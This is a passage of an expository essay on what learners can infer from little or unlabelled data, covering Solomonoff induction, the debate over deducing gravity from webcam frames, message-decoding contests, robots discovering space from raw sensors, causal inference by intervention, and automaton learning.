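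One obstacle is that no program can carry out the calculation. It would have to consider every possible program, including ones that run forever without producing another bit, and there is no general way to tell which those are. Any feasible learner can also fall far short of the ideal. For example, a cryptographic random number generator is a short program that starts from a short secret key, so Solomonoff's predictor would soon predict its output, but no known feasible method can do better than chance. Lu and colleagues mention a universal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter based on Solomonoff's ideas, but say it is unclear how this work could lead to practical agents that use data efficiently.

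K also depends on the programming language. Adding a translator lets a program in one language run in another, so the two values of K differ by at most the translator's length. Over an endless stream of data, that difference becomes negligible. With only a few images, it can change which hypothesis ranks first, because one language might express Einstein's equations in a single symbol and need a long program for Newton's, or the reverse.

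For an agent that acts, the bound covers only predictions along the history that the agent produces. A robot that never leaves its charger would soon predict the view from there very well, but its predictions about what would happen if it pushed the door at the end of the corridor could stay poor forever without adding to the total error. Good predictions also don't determine what the observations are about. The one-bit thermostat, for example, could not distinguish a room from a tank.

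### Three frames of a falling apple

*That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008) makes the best-known claim about how much could be learned from a little data. It describes a fictional Earth where the average IQ is 140 and the stars start to flicker, one each second. Each star either brightens or dims by a factor of 256, so people receive one bit a second. After a month and a half they have 4,194,304 bits. They notice that neighbouring groups of 32 bits are similar and that the pattern nearly repeats after 16,384 bits, and conclude that they are looking at a grid of 32-bit cells, 512 wide and 256 high.

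One of their two leading theories treats the grid as a picture of objects in five-dimensional space. To guard against theories that merely fit the data used to form them, they show talented students the first 32 rows and test how well the students' theories predict the other 224. A second grid arrives ten years later and fits small movements of the objects in the five-dimensional space, which rules out the rival theory. The third grid gives information about acceleration, and by the fifth, the new data are almost exactly what they expected.

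Yudkowsky's moral is that even Einstein used only a tiny fraction of the information in his observations. He claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might still rank Newton's theory higher. He accepts the limits set by information theory. A new bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, a redundant message conveys no more than its compressed version, and a bit carries no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. He argues, however, that people fall far short of these limits. The story illustrates that view but isn't evidence for it, since Yudkowsky decided which theories would succeed.

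titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, replied in 2023 that the frames don't contain the evidence the conclusion would need. titotal grants that a superintelligence could learn a lot from the first images. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, the marks near its centre move further than those near its edge, while some marks disappear on one side and others appear on the other. This suggests a solid object in three dimensions. A third frame can reveal that its speed is changing. After that, each new frame adds less, and it is hard to see what the 2,001st frame of a steady fall could add to the first 2,000.

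The apple's fall itself reveals little about gravity. Suppose a webcam takes 30 frames a second and its 480 rows of pixels cover a height of one metre. The apple's positions in three frames give one estimate of its acceleration, about five pixels per frame per frame. The predictions of general relativity and Newton's theory for such a fall differ by roughly one part in a billion, or a few billionths of a pixel, which is too small for the camera to detect. The camera also couldn't detect that gravity weakens with height, as an inverse-square law requires, because it weakens by only about three parts in ten million over a metre.

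A second apple wouldn't help, because the attraction between two apples is too weak to have an effect visible on a webcam. By titotal's calculation, two apples of 0.1 kg half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about two trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. In ten seconds the attraction would move each apple about a nanometre. (The distance titotal gives is a tenth of that, apparently because the force wasn't divided by the mass.) Two apples that fall side by side without visibly approaching each other even seem to be evidence against the idea that masses attract. To explain the fall by attraction, a learner would have to suppose that there is an unseen object some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than an apple. It would be simpler to suppose that everything accelerates downwards, or that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship.

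Part of the disagreement is about what "under consideration" means. titotal takes it to mean that the frames would raise the theory's probability to a respectable level. If it means only that the theory would be on the list of candidates, the claim is about the prior, and a mind that had already explored the relevant mathematics might list general relativity before seeing any frames. In the comments on titotal's post, one commenter argued that general relativity might be about as simple as Newton's theory when written as an equation, however hard it is to simulate. titotal replied that Newton's law takes far fewer symbols. Their dispute shows how much the choice of language for writing theories matters when the data can't be used to choose between them.

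Other commenters pointed out that a real photograph contains far more than the position of an apple, including shadows, refraction in drops of water, and coloured fringes where the lens bends different colours by different amounts. They suggested that a superintelligence might work out the laws of light from these effects and then get from those laws to relativity, as Einstein did. titotal replied that three broad colour channels don't amount to a spectrum, and that a learner with no concept of temperature couldn't interpret one anyway. Another commenter doubted that an ordinary camera would record such effects clearly enough to stand out from the noise.

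They also disagreed about how many bits a hypothesis needs. One commenter guessed that general relativity and quantum theory would fit into less than a kilobyte, so a few megabytes of image data should be more than enough. Another replied that to predict the pixels, a hypothesis also has to specify that there is a camera, that it is on a planet and that the planet has apples, which takes many more bits than the physical laws do. A predictor like Solomonoff's, which penalizes every bit equally, might assign more probability to more complicated laws if they made the connection to the pixels simpler.

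titotal had also set a trap. The post shows one image of an apple and one of grass, and invites readers to work out how a superintelligence could deduce general relativity from them. Both are computer graphics, made by programs that contain neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's. A learner that confidently inferred general relativity from these pixels would have been wrong about the process that produced them.

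On gravity, titotal has the stronger argument, because the relevant differences are millions of times smaller than a pixel. The suggestion about light is harder to dismiss, but nobody in the discussion showed that a webcam image contains the measurements it would need. Yudkowsky is still right that people leave a great deal of information unused, and that a stronger reasoner could learn much more about whatever the frames do record.

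### Attempts to decode unfamiliar data

Some participants in the debate doubted that anyone could make sense of a file in an unknown format, let alone infer physics from it. In June 2022 a LessWrong user ran a contest to test this. Contestants received a binary file and had two weeks to find the process that generated it. The file contained 2,095 numbers of 64 bits each, about 134,000 bits in all.

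The generating program starts with the numbers 1.3, 2.1 and −0.5 and works along the list, adding new numbers at the end. If the next two numbers, a and b, are both between −2 and 2, it adds ab + 1, a − b and b − a, and moves forward two places. Otherwise, it adds half of a and moves forward one place. The list continues with 0.65, 1.05, 0.675, −1.15 and 1.15.

The contestants needed only two days. Some noticed that the bytes followed a pattern that repeated every eight places, and one recognized the standard format in which computers store decimal numbers. Once the numbers were decoded, others spotted pairs that differed only in sign, and values that were half of earlier ones. The winner used these clues to write a program of about twenty lines that exactly reproduced the file, which was over a hundred thousand bits long. The contestants did this without searching through all possible programs.

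Several participants complained that the encoding was too easy, since any programmer might try the standard format early on. The organizer agreed and regretted the choice. He added that the file had recorded every step of the process, whereas a scientist usually gets a few measurements from a much larger system. He still counted the result as a point in favour of intelligence. But he warned future organizers that they could make the task nearly impossible by using the output of a cryptographic random number generator, even though the program that generated it would be just as short.

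*Challenge: A Much More Alien Message* was a harder follow-up. Its generating program was about as long as the first one and used only whole-number arithmetic, logic and lists, but took nearly ten minutes to run. The organizer wanted to show that even fairly simple programs are very hard for people to recover from their output, and expected to be "shocked" if anyone succeeded. No one had posted a solution under the challenge by May 2024. Solomonoff's bound depends only on the length of the shortest program, which was similar in the two contests, so the bound can't explain why the second was so much harder.

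In another follow-up, a sceptic disguised a photograph as the output of an alien sensor. The file stored each pixel as a 24-bit number, split into four groups of six bits, with a seventh bit added to each group as an error check. The file also had a header, added noise and a mosaic of colour filters like the one in a digital camera. One solver treated the file as groups of seven bits, took every fourth group and got a grey image of a bismuth crystal, 1,000 pixels by 600. He worked out most of the format, including the range of the noise, only after he had this image. The sceptic admitted that the hard part was over once someone could see the picture.

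This trial also tested the idea that compressing data well requires understanding what it is about. Before the trial, a participant predicted that the best compression would come from a model of the scene and a program to render it. The solver's best version took up about 712,000 bytes, and he estimated that around 465,000 of these were needed for the noise alone. The rest came from knowledge of the file format and general-purpose compression, without any description of a crystal. For a single image, a model of the object would have taken more bits than it saved.

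The largest trial, *A Sign in Space*, was an art project. In May 2023, a European Space Agency (ESA) spacecraft orbiting Mars transmitted a message that the artist Daniela de Paulis had designed with a programmer and an astronomer. About 5,000 volunteers extracted it from the radio signal within ten days, according to ESA's *Alien signal decoded* (2024). Scientific American's *Can You Decode an Alien Message?* reports that they filtered 4.8 gigabytes of recordings down to an 8.2-kilobyte image of white dots in five clusters. They then got stuck trying to interpret the image. They pursued about thirty ideas, including star maps, Morse code and molecules, and one volunteer described how hard it was to tell real patterns from projected ones.

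A father and daughter, Ken and Keli Chaffin, found the answer after a year. According to the SETI Institute (2024), they treated the image as the starting state of a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change step by step according to a fixed rule. Their rule divides the grid into two-by-two blocks. If a block contains exactly one white dot, the dot moves anticlockwise to the next corner. They took the one-dot condition from instructions in the message's header. After 6,625 steps, the 625 dots formed diagrams of five amino acids, then scattered again at the next step.

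The rule is reversible, so the Chaffins could run it backwards from the diagrams to the original image. The two images therefore contain the same information, given the rule and the number of steps. Consistent with the data-processing inequality, a year of effort by thousands of people added no information to the 8.2 kilobytes, but it turned scattered dots into a picture that a chemist could read. The message's purpose remains open to interpretation, and ESA quotes de Paulis as saying that she is less interested in the solution than in how people try to find meaning.

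In 1974 astronomers used the Arecibo radio telescope to send a much shorter message into space, made of 1,679 bits that form a picture when arranged in 73 rows of 23. The astronomer Frank Drake had tried the message on his colleagues, and Scientific American reports that none of them could interpret it. The number of bits was meant as a clue to the picture's dimensions, since 1,679 is the product of two primes, 23 and 73, and the bits fill no other rectangle except a single line. Science News explains that the picture looks like a random mess with any other row length. The computer scientist Hector Zenil has since developed a mathematical method to find the number and size of a message's dimensions from its bits.

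All of these trials tested people who had spent a lifetime learning about the world. The contestants knew how computers store numbers, and the Chaffins could recognize an amino acid. The people who made the messages also wanted someone to solve them, or at least chose puzzles with a definite answer, and data from nature isn't selected that way. The trials therefore can't show how much data a learner with no prior knowledge would need. They show that people can sometimes recover a short rule from a small file, and that finding the rule can be much harder than getting enough data to identify it.

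The bismuth photograph suggests how much the solver relied on prior knowledge. Someone who knows what a million kinds of object look like needs only about 20 bits to pick out one of them, because log₂ 1,000,000 is just under 20. The file held many times that. But it contained nothing about bismuth being a metal, melting at 271 °C or being heavy to lift. The solver could have looked up these facts once he had the name, whereas a learner with only the file would have had just a picture of some coloured steps.

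## Can an agent work out what its unlabelled sensors and motors are connected to?

A new robot's learning program receives one list of numbers and sends out another. Unless a designer labels them, the program has no direct indication that, for example, the seventh input is a light level or the second output is the speed of the left wheel. Several groups of researchers have asked how much a program could work out about the robot's body and the space around it from the numbers alone. Dennett's thermostat had too few connections to settle what its states were about, but these programs have dozens or hundreds and can compare them with one another.

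### From 29 numbers to a map

Pierce and Kuipers (1997), in *Map Learning with Uninterpreted Sensors and Effectors*, gave a program control of a simulated robot in a six-by-four-metre room. The program received 29 numbers and sent two, ten times a second. It started with no information about what the numbers meant, except that nothing changes when both outputs are zero. Of the inputs, 24 were distances to the nearest obstacle in 24 directions, capped at one metre. One of these sensors was broken and always read 0.2. Another input was the battery's voltage, and the last four came from a compass. The outputs set the speeds of the robot's right and left treads.

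The program began by moving at random, with a new pair of outputs every second. After five minutes it compared every pair of inputs in two ways. One measure was the average difference between their readings at the same moment:

d(i, j) = average over time of |x_i(t) − x_j(t)|

The other measure compared how often each input took each value. Distance sensors that point in nearly the same direction usually face the same wall, so they are similar by both measures. Sensors on opposite sides of the robot can have very different readings, but a chain of similar neighbours links them. The program followed these chains to put the 23 working distance sensors into one group, and left each of the other six inputs on its own.

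Next, the program looked for an arrangement of points, one per sensor, in which the distance between any two points equals d for those two sensors. If d is 1 between sensors A and B, 1 between B and C, and 2 between A and C, the three points fit on a line. If d between A and C were also 1, the points would form a triangle and need two dimensions. An exact arrangement of 23 points can need as many as 22 dimensions, but two accounted for most of the variation. In two dimensions the points formed a ring, with a gap where the broken sensor belonged.

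With this layout the program could detect motion. If the lowest reading passes from one sensor to its neighbour, the pattern has moved round the ring. For 20 minutes the program tried a range of output pairs and averaged the motion it detected for each. It then applied principal component analysis, which finds a few patterns that combine to reproduce most of the data. The strongest pattern was a rotation and the next was a forward movement. Outputs of −0.66 and 0.74, which drive one tread backwards and the other forwards, best produced the rotation, and outputs of 0.74 and 0.68 best produced the forward movement. The program now had one control for turning and one for advancing. It would have arrived at the same two controls on a robot with a different drive, because it defined them by their effects on the sensors.

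The program then generated new quantities from the readings, such as the largest, the smallest and the local minima around the ring, and tested whether it could predict how its actions would change them. It could do so only for the local minima. Each local minimum is the distance to a wall, although the program had no concept of a wall. Turning leaves this distance unchanged. Advancing reduces it if the minimum is towards the front of the ring, increases it if the minimum is towards the back, and has no effect if the minimum is directly to one side.

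These predictions were enough to construct control laws. To reach a chosen distance from the wall, the program advanced or reversed until the local minimum had the right value. To follow the wall, it waited until the minimum was directly to one side, then advanced, making small turns to correct any drift. Each behaviour ended when a new one became possible, for example at a corner. The program named each distinct set of readings, or view, at these stopping points, and stored what it had done as triples of a view, an action and the next view. During one circuit of the room, in which the experimenters chose among the available behaviours, it identified 12 views and recognized the corner where it had been before. The triples are a small world model, because they predict what the robot will observe after each action.

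When Pierce and Kuipers moved the robot to a T-shaped corridor and made it relearn its behaviours, the sensor layout and two controls it had already learned still worked. The relearned behaviours then worked unchanged in an empty room. The methods for sensors and motors also worked on a very different robot, a small camera that moved over a photograph of the Oregon coast. The program worked out that the camera's 25 light sensors formed a five-by-five grid, and that its three outputs gave three independent motions, two sliding and one rotating.

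### What the method takes for granted

The central assumption is that, at almost every moment, each sensor reading changes at a rate that is roughly a linear function of the outputs. For example, running the treads twice as fast makes a distance shrink twice as fast. This lets the program generalize from a sample of outputs to all of them. In the simulated world, only the robot moved, it stopped immediately when its outputs were zero, and its sensors had no noise.

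The sensors must also form an array dense enough that neighbouring sensors give similar readings. Pierce and Kuipers suggest that four distance sensors might be too few. The surroundings must not make sensors that are far apart give similar readings too. In a room six metres long and half a metre wide, sensors on opposite sides of the robot often had similar readings, since both faced a nearby wall or both faced down the room. As a result, the best layout needed four dimensions, and the program found three controls when there were only two. In a circular room, the program got the layout and the controls right but found no quantity that it could reliably predict, because the robot could never advance far alongside the curved wall without changing its distance from it.

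Pierce and Kuipers also built in a lot of mathematics, including statistics and templates for control laws. They call their result an existence proof, and it does prove that a learner can build a simple map from unlabelled numbers without built-in facts about distance sensors or treads. It doesn't show that a learner without those mathematical tools would do the same.

### Changes that movement can cancel

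Grouping neighbours would fail if each input were a mixture of signals from many sensors, because then no two inputs would be neighbours. A different approach starts from the mathematician Henri Poincaré's suggestion, around 1900, that we learn about space through "compensable" changes, which are those we can cancel by moving. If a red ball in front of you moves a metre away, the image on your retina changes, but you can restore it by walking a metre in the same direction. If the ball turns blue, no walk will restore the image, so that change isn't compensable.

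*Discovering space* (Laflaquière, O'Regan and colleagues, 2018) explains why a learner that starts with no concept of space can use this test. Such a learner can only distinguish changes that occur while it is sending motor commands from changes that occur while it is not. Some changes occur in both classes, because moving an eye to the left has the same effect on its readings as moving the whole scene to the right. A change in an object's colour occurs only among the changes the learner doesn't cause, and a change in its own sensor's sensitivity only among those it does. The overlap between the classes doesn't depend on which objects are present or how the sensors encode them.

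Philipona, O'Regan and Nadal (2003), in *Is There Something Out There?*, turned this idea into a procedure by which a simulated organism with arbitrary wiring can deduce the dimension of the space it is in. The procedure counts the independent ways in which the readings can change. Let p be the number when only the body moves, e the number when only the surroundings move, and b the number when both do. For small changes, each set of possibilities forms a flat space of directions, and a standard rule of linear algebra gives the dimension of the overlap:

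d = p + e − b

Suppose a camera that can widen or narrow its iris slides along a rail, facing two lamps that slide along a parallel rail. Its images depend on three quantities: the position of each lamp relative to the camera, and the width of the iris. The camera can change its readings in two independent ways, by sliding and by adjusting the iris, so p = 2. The lamps can also change them in two ways, so e = 2. Together they can vary all three quantities, so b = 3 and d = 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. The overlap is the change produced when both lamps slide the same distance in the same direction, which the camera can cancel by sliding with them. The value of d is correct because the camera and lamps move in only one dimension.

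Scrambling the readings doesn't change the count as long as no information is lost, but there must be enough readings. If the camera sent only two numbers, b could not exceed 2, and the formula would give 2 + 2 − 2 = 2.

### The virtual rat

In *Perception of the structure of the physical world using unknown multimodal sensors*, Philipona, O'Regan and colleagues applied the same count to a simulated rat's head. It had two eyes with 40 light-sensitive cells each, two ears and eight whiskers, which together produced 90 signals. A random mixture turned these signals into 300 inputs, each combining sight, sound and touch. Another random mixture turned 300 outputs into 16 controls. Six controls moved and turned the head, and each eye had three for its direction, one for its pupil and one for its eyelids. The surroundings consisted of nine sources that could move independently.

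The learning program first varied its commands while the sources stayed still, and found 14 independent kinds of change. It found 14 rather than 16 because closing the eyelids and narrowing the pupil have the same effect, reducing the light that reaches an eye. It then held its commands fixed while the sources moved, and found 27 independent kinds of change, three for each source. Together, the two sets spanned 35 dimensions.

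| What moves | Camera on a rail | Virtual rat |
|---|---|---|
| Only the body (p) | 2 | 14 |
| Only the surroundings (e) | 2 | 27 |
| Both (b) | 3 | 35 |
| Overlap (d = p + e − b) | 1 | 6 |

A rigid object can move in six independent ways in three dimensions, because it can travel in three directions and turn about three axes. The program also computed commands that produced these six kinds of movement. These commands moved the head as a rigid whole, whereas the earlier random commands had moved the head, eyes and lids in unrelated directions.

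The rat's six movements were still arbitrary mixtures of travel and rotation. To separate travel from rotation, a program has to examine how movements combine, since turning and then advancing leads to a different place from advancing and then turning. Philipona and colleagues described how to do this but had not yet built it into the simulation. Without that step, a count of six could also come from a flat world, which has three rigid movements, plus three unrelated changes that the agent could cancel.

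Such extra dimensions are easy to produce. If the lamps facing the camera could dim together, the camera could cancel the change by opening its iris. Then e would be 3, b would still be 3, and d would be 2, so brightness would count as a dimension of space. This didn't happen with the rat because its sources never changed in brightness.

At minimum, the agent needs b independent readings, the ability to move its sensors in every way that it is to discover, and surroundings that move in enough ways. A single small lamp in three dimensions gives e = 3, so d can't reach 6. Two lamps are still too few, because a turn about the line that joins them has no visible effect. Three lamps that are not in a line are enough. The Neurorobotics Project's *Source code for sensorimotor_dependencies.organisms*, which appears to re-create the bodies from the 2003 letter, uses three lights with an organism that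 has four joints and two eyes. The agent also needs periods when the surroundings hold still, and some way to recognize them. The experimenters arranged this for the rat.

### A space made of sound

*Space as an Invention of Active Agents* (Terekhov and O'Regan, 2016) shows how an agent could construct a representation of a particular displacement, which counting dimensions doesn't provide. The paper's simplest agent has a single light sensor that a muscle moves from side to side within the agent's body. The agent receives the sensor's reading and a muscle signal that is a distorted measure of the sensor's position.

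Suppose the muscle signal is the square of the position in centimetres. The agent scans a scene and records the light reading at each muscle signal. The scene then shifts by one centimetre, and the agent scans again. The reading it used to get at signal 4 now occurs at 9, the one from 9 at 16, and the one from 16 at 25. These pairs define a function, φ, from old muscle signals to new ones. If a different scene shifts by one centimetre, the readings will be different but the pairs will be the same. So φ represents the displacement, regardless of what moves. Applying φ twice takes 4 to 16 and 9 to 25, which represents a shift of two centimetres.

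With one sensor, many readings would match by accident. Terekhov and O'Regan therefore simulated a retina with nine light sensors that slides in two dimensions, and eight signals that indicate its position. The agent scanned scenes of 200 lights before and after many jumps, and collected 8,281 different functions. It could then recognize a displacement as the same whether it happened to a circle, a square, a triangle or a star. It could also distinguish its own jumps from a stretching of the scene, and recognize that paths with two, three or four segments led to the same place as a direct jump. Scenes that changed shape yielded fewer than 3% as many matching pairs as a rigid shift, so they didn't disrupt the learning.

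The properties that such an agent treats as spatial depend on what it can do. This retina could slide but not turn, so the agent treated position as spatial and orientation as a non-spatial property, like colour. *Learning agent's spatial configuration* (2018) describes a simulated arm whose retina could also turn. It reports that the arm's learned representation had the shape of a plane combined with a circle, the plane for position and the circle for orientation. If an agent could stretch its retina and things in its world often stretched, it would treat stretching as a kind of movement.

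An agent can even construct a space where there is none. Terekhov and O'Regan describe one that only hears, through a single hair cell that vibrates most strongly at one pitch. It can change that pitch by stiffening the cell. When a chord moves up by some interval, the agent can restore the old reading by tuning the cell up by the same interval. It finds the same functions for single notes and for chords, so it ends up with displacements, relative positions and an unchanging background, all in pitch. By the same logic, a thermostat with a finely graded thermometer and an adjustable heater would have a one-dimensional space of temperature (1 + 1 − 1 = 1 in the formula), because it can cancel a fall in the outdoor temperature with more heat.

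Terekhov and O'Regan suggest that physical space might not exist, and that our own sense of it might be a convenient simplification. The hearing agent shows only that an agent can have an idea of space without being in one. It still depends on a real regularity, that chords keep their shape when they change key, and its functions predict what it will hear. If the agent is mistaken, its mistake is like that of the thermostat that can't distinguish a room from a tank.

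### When prediction alone produces a map

All the methods so far include a procedure for finding spatial structure. Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz (2019), in *Unsupervised Emergence of Egocentric Spatial Structure from Sensorimotor Prediction*, tested whether such structure would appear in an ordinary neural network trained only to predict. The network predicted the next sensor readings from the current readings and the current and next motor settings. Part of it first converted each set of three motor settings into three new numbers. The experiment tested whether these numbers would come to match the sensor's true position, although nothing in the training rewarded any particular arrangement of them.

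One of the simulated worlds was a ten-by-ten grid with four readings per square, whose edges wrapped around. Three motor settings controlled the sensor's position, two of them in a distorted way and one with no effect at all. The other world was a room with 16 objects, in which an arm with three joints carried a camera. The camera's 768 numbers reached the network as a plain list, with no indication of which pixels were adjacent. In each world the researchers compared three ways of gathering experience, with 50 runs of each:

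- The surroundings moved at random between the first reading and the second.
- The surroundings never moved.
- The surroundings stayed still during each pair of readings and moved before the next pair.

In the grid, the first kind of experience made accurate prediction impossible, and the three numbers showed no orderly pattern. When the surroundings never moved, the network predicted well and gave nearby positions similar numbers, but the numbers did not reflect how far apart the positions were. When the surroundings moved between pairs, the numbers also reflected relative distances, apart from an overall stretch or slant that the measure of success allowed for.

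Movement of the surroundings helps because it lets the network compare distances in different places. Suppose one motion of the arm takes the camera from a view of a lamp to a view of a plant. After the room shifts, a different motion, from a different starting posture, takes it from the same view of the lamp to the same view of the plant. The two motions must have carried the camera the same distance in the same direction, although the joints turned by different amounts. If the network encodes them as the same step, it can use what it has learned about one to predict the results of the other.

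The results in the room were similar, with two exceptions. Even when the room moved during each pair, the network recovered part of the layout. Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz attribute this to the walls, since a camera at the far right of the arm's reach never gets the views from the far left of the room. When the room never moved, the network sometimes gave similar numbers to distant positions that happened to look alike, an ambiguity that moving the room removed.

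This method needs motor settings that correspond to definite postures, or sensors that report the posture. It also needs a sensor rich enough to distinguish most positions, and surroundings that alternate between holding still and shifting. The office robot could meet the last condition by parking, moving its camera arm about, rolling a short way and repeating, since each roll would shift the building relative to the arm's base. A pile of unrelated photographs would be more like the first kind of experience. The next section covers what acting contributes beyond such comparisons, above all in separating causes from effects.

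### Geometry without objects

These programs recover how their inputs and outputs relate to one another and some of the geometry behind those relations, but not what the sensors measure. Pierce and Kuipers's program never had to treat its ring of readings as distances, and its methods would have run the same way on any other quantity that varied smoothly around the robot.

These methods also don't divide the world into objects. The virtual rat's program found 27 ways for its surroundings to change, which was correct for nine small sources with three coordinates each. But four solid objects, each with three coordinates for position and three for orientation, plus one small source would also give 27, so the program couldn't tell from this number how many objects there were. Philipona and colleagues describe extracting objects as their ultimate goal and don't claim to have achieved it. Laflaquière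 and Garcia Ortiz's network represents only the position of its own sensor relative to its base, and they leave mapping the positions of other objects to later work.

People would be even harder to deal with, because someone who crosses the room while waving changes the robot's sensory input in ways that no movement of the robot can fully cancel. The simulations did not include anyone moving like this. Pierce and Kuipers propose that a robot could first learn to navigate by their methods and then use other techniques to find out what happens when it pushes objects, flips switches or opens doors.

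None of these programs used a reward, either. They moved at random or received randomly sampled postures, which spread their experience over many situations. Pierce and Kuipers point out that their methods could run in the background while a robot pursues a goal, but the robot would then gather biased experience. For example, a robot that has learned to avoid walls would collect few readings near them.

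## What does acting add to watching?

Suppose the office robot can see a corridor light and hear a ventilation fan. A hidden timer keeps the light on half the time. The fan runs 90% of the time when the light is on and 10% when it is off. Two wirings would produce this pattern. In wiring A, the timer controls the light, and the light's circuit drives the fan through a faulty relay that puts the fan in the wrong state one time in ten. In wiring B, the timer controls the light and the fan separately, and the faulty relay sits between the timer and the fan.

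A robot that only watches sees the same statistics under both wirings, so watching can't help it work out which one the building has. But the robot can press the light switch, which overrides the timer, while the timer has the light off.

| What happens | Chance that the fan runs in wiring A | Chance that the fan runs in wiring B |
|---|---|---|
| Timer has the light on, robot watches | 90% | 90% |
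| Timer has the light off, robot watches | 10% | 10% |
| Timer has the light off, robot switches it on | 90% | 10% |

If the robot starts with even odds and the fan runs after the press, the probability of wiring A rises to 0.9. If the relay's errors on the two presses are independent, a second press with the same result raises it to about 0.99. Watching alone would leave it at 0.5, however long the robot watched. The order of events wouldn't help either, since the fan could start a second after the light in both wirings.

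The robot has to press the switch while the light is off, because pressing it while the light is already on changes nothing. A robot that had learned to press the switch only at the same hours as the timer would learn nothing about the wiring, even though it acted every day.

Causality researchers write P(fan | light on) for the chance that the fan runs when we see the light on, and P(fan | do(light on)) for the chance that it runs when something outside the system turns the light on. *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026) defines the second quantity by removing every influence that normally determines the variable being set. P(fan | light on) is 0.9 in both wirings. P(fan | do(light on)), averaged over the timer's two states, is 0.9 in wiring A and 0.5 in wiring B. *Directed Information* (2026) uses the same arrangement as wiring B, a common cause with no influence between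 its two effects, to show that dependence need not mean causation.

### Why more data doesn't help

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), the computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions into three levels. The lowest concerns association, or what we can expect to see given what we have seen. The next concerns intervention, such as what would happen to sales if a shop doubled a price. Past sales alone can't answer that, because customers may react to the new price in ways they had no reason to before. The highest concerns counterfactuals, or what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Questions at each level can be answered with information from that level or a higher one, but not from lower levels alone.

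Bareinboim and colleagues proved in 2022 that this gap is normal. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) explains that for almost all causal models, observational data leave some questions about interventions open, because another model would produce exactly the same observations but respond differently to some action.

*The Causal Description Gap* (2026) measures how much information about interventions can be missing however much an agent observes. Even in simple networks of n yes-or-no variables, the number of missing bits can grow in proportion to n². In the robot's corridor, only one bit is missing, and a single well-timed press supplies about half of it.

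These results apply when the learner starts without causal assumptions. With some assumptions, watching can be enough. *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (2023) notes that an additional source of randomness can reveal the direction of influence. Suppose cleaners sometimes press the corridor switch at random, and the robot can see the timer's dial. When the light and the dial don't match, the fan follows the light in wiring A and the dial in wiring B, so the robot can learn the wiring without touching anything. But it has to assume that the cleaners' reasons for pressing the switch have nothing to do with the fan. If they switch on the light whenever they hear the fan, the robot could mistake wiring B for wiring A.

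Scientists often have to rely on such assumptions. *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* gives the example of stress during pregnancy, which nobody may induce to study its effect on the fetus. Researchers instead assume a diagram of what influences what, and work out whether they can then calculate the effect from the observations. That diagram comes from outside the data, so for a learning agent it is another input.

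### Two dark rooms

Acting can also reveal the current state of a system whose rules the agent already has. Imagine a lit lobby and two dark storerooms, north and south, that look exactly alike. Each room has a left door and a right door, and every door works in only one direction:

| Room | Light | Left door leads to | Right door leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| North storeroom | Dark | Lobby | South storeroom |
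| South storeroom | Dark | Lobby | Lobby |
| Lobby | Lit | North storeroom | Back into the lobby |

A robot that wakes in one of two dark storerooms and stays still will never find out which one it is in. If it goes through the right-hand door, it will know at once. If the next room is dark, the robot started in the north storeroom and is now in the south one. If the next room is light, it started in the south storeroom and is now in the lobby. The left-hand door is less informative because it leads to the lobby from either storeroom, so the robot would know where it is but could never work out where it started.

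The robot's task is much harder without the table. It must then infer an unknown finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states, from the automaton's inputs and outputs. *The Design and Analysis of Efficient Learning Algorithms* (Schapire, 1991) motivates this problem with a robot that must discover the structure of unfamiliar surroundings by experiment.

An earlier method, Dana Angluin's L* algorithm, requires a reset that returns the machine to the same starting state before every experiment. It keeps a table with a row for each sequence of actions used to reach a state and a column for each further sequence used as a test. Each cell records the observation after the row's actions are followed by the column's. If two rows match, the algorithm treats them as the same state. Once every action from every known state leads to a known state, it draws a map. A teacher then confirms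 the map or supplies a counterexample, a sequence of actions for which the map gives the wrong result. The algorithm uses the counterexample to find a state it had missed.

A robot in a building can't be reset, so each experiment starts wherever the last one ended. In *Inference of finite automata using homing sequences* (1989), Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire showed how to learn an automaton without resets. A homing sequence is a series of actions chosen so that the observations made during it determine the final state. Every finite automaton has one. In the three rooms, "take the right door" is enough. If the robot sees dark then dark, it is in the south storeroom. If it sees dark then lit, or lit then lit, it is in the lobby.

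Easwaran (2005) explains the method in *Inferring Automata and its Application to Compositional Verification*. The robot runs the homing sequence and notes what it sees. It keeps a separate copy of Angluin's table for each result and carries out the next experiment for the matching copy. It can't choose its starting state, but it can recognize one it has used before and continue from there. At least one copy makes progress each time, and one eventually becomes a correct map.

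The robot can start with an empty homing sequence, which means it treats all dark rooms as the same place. At some point it will take the right door from "the dark room" and find darkness, and at another time it will find light. A deterministic machine can't respond in two ways to the same action in the same state, so there must be at least two dark rooms. The robot adds "take the right door" to its homing sequence, discards its tables and starts again. With n states, it has to do this at most n − 1 times.

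Easwaran's bound on the total number of actions grows roughly as n⁶ log n, where n is the number of rooms, if the counterexamples aren't much longer than n steps. Doubling the number of rooms therefore multiplies the bound by more than 64. That is a lot of actions, but far fewer than an exponential search would take.

The method assumes that the machine is finite and deterministic, and that the robot can get from any state to any other. These are strong assumptions, and Rivest and Schapire acknowledge in *Diversity-Based Inference of Finite Automata* that real environments may not be deterministic or finite. The method also needs the teacher. Suppose a fourth room opens only after one particular sequence of twenty left and right turns. There are 1,048,576 such sequences, and without the teacher, a robot that has tried half of them may have no sign that the room exists. An interface can therefore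 allow the right experiment without giving the agent a practical way to find it.

Some machines are easier to learn. Easwaran describes a version that needs no teacher when no action ever merges two states, though the left door does merge states here. *Exactly Learning Automata of Small Cover Time* drops the teacher for machines in which a random walk soon visits every state. *Efficient Learning of Typical Finite Automata from Random Walks* (Freund, Kearns and colleagues, 1996) goes further by having the learner only watch as random inputs drive the machine. These machines can have any layout, but each state's appearance is random, so few states are likely to be hard to tell apart. Even this learner has a record of the actions as well as the observations. Without the record of actions, a robot in the storerooms couldn't tell whether light had followed a left or a right turn.

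### The kitten that walked and the kitten that rode

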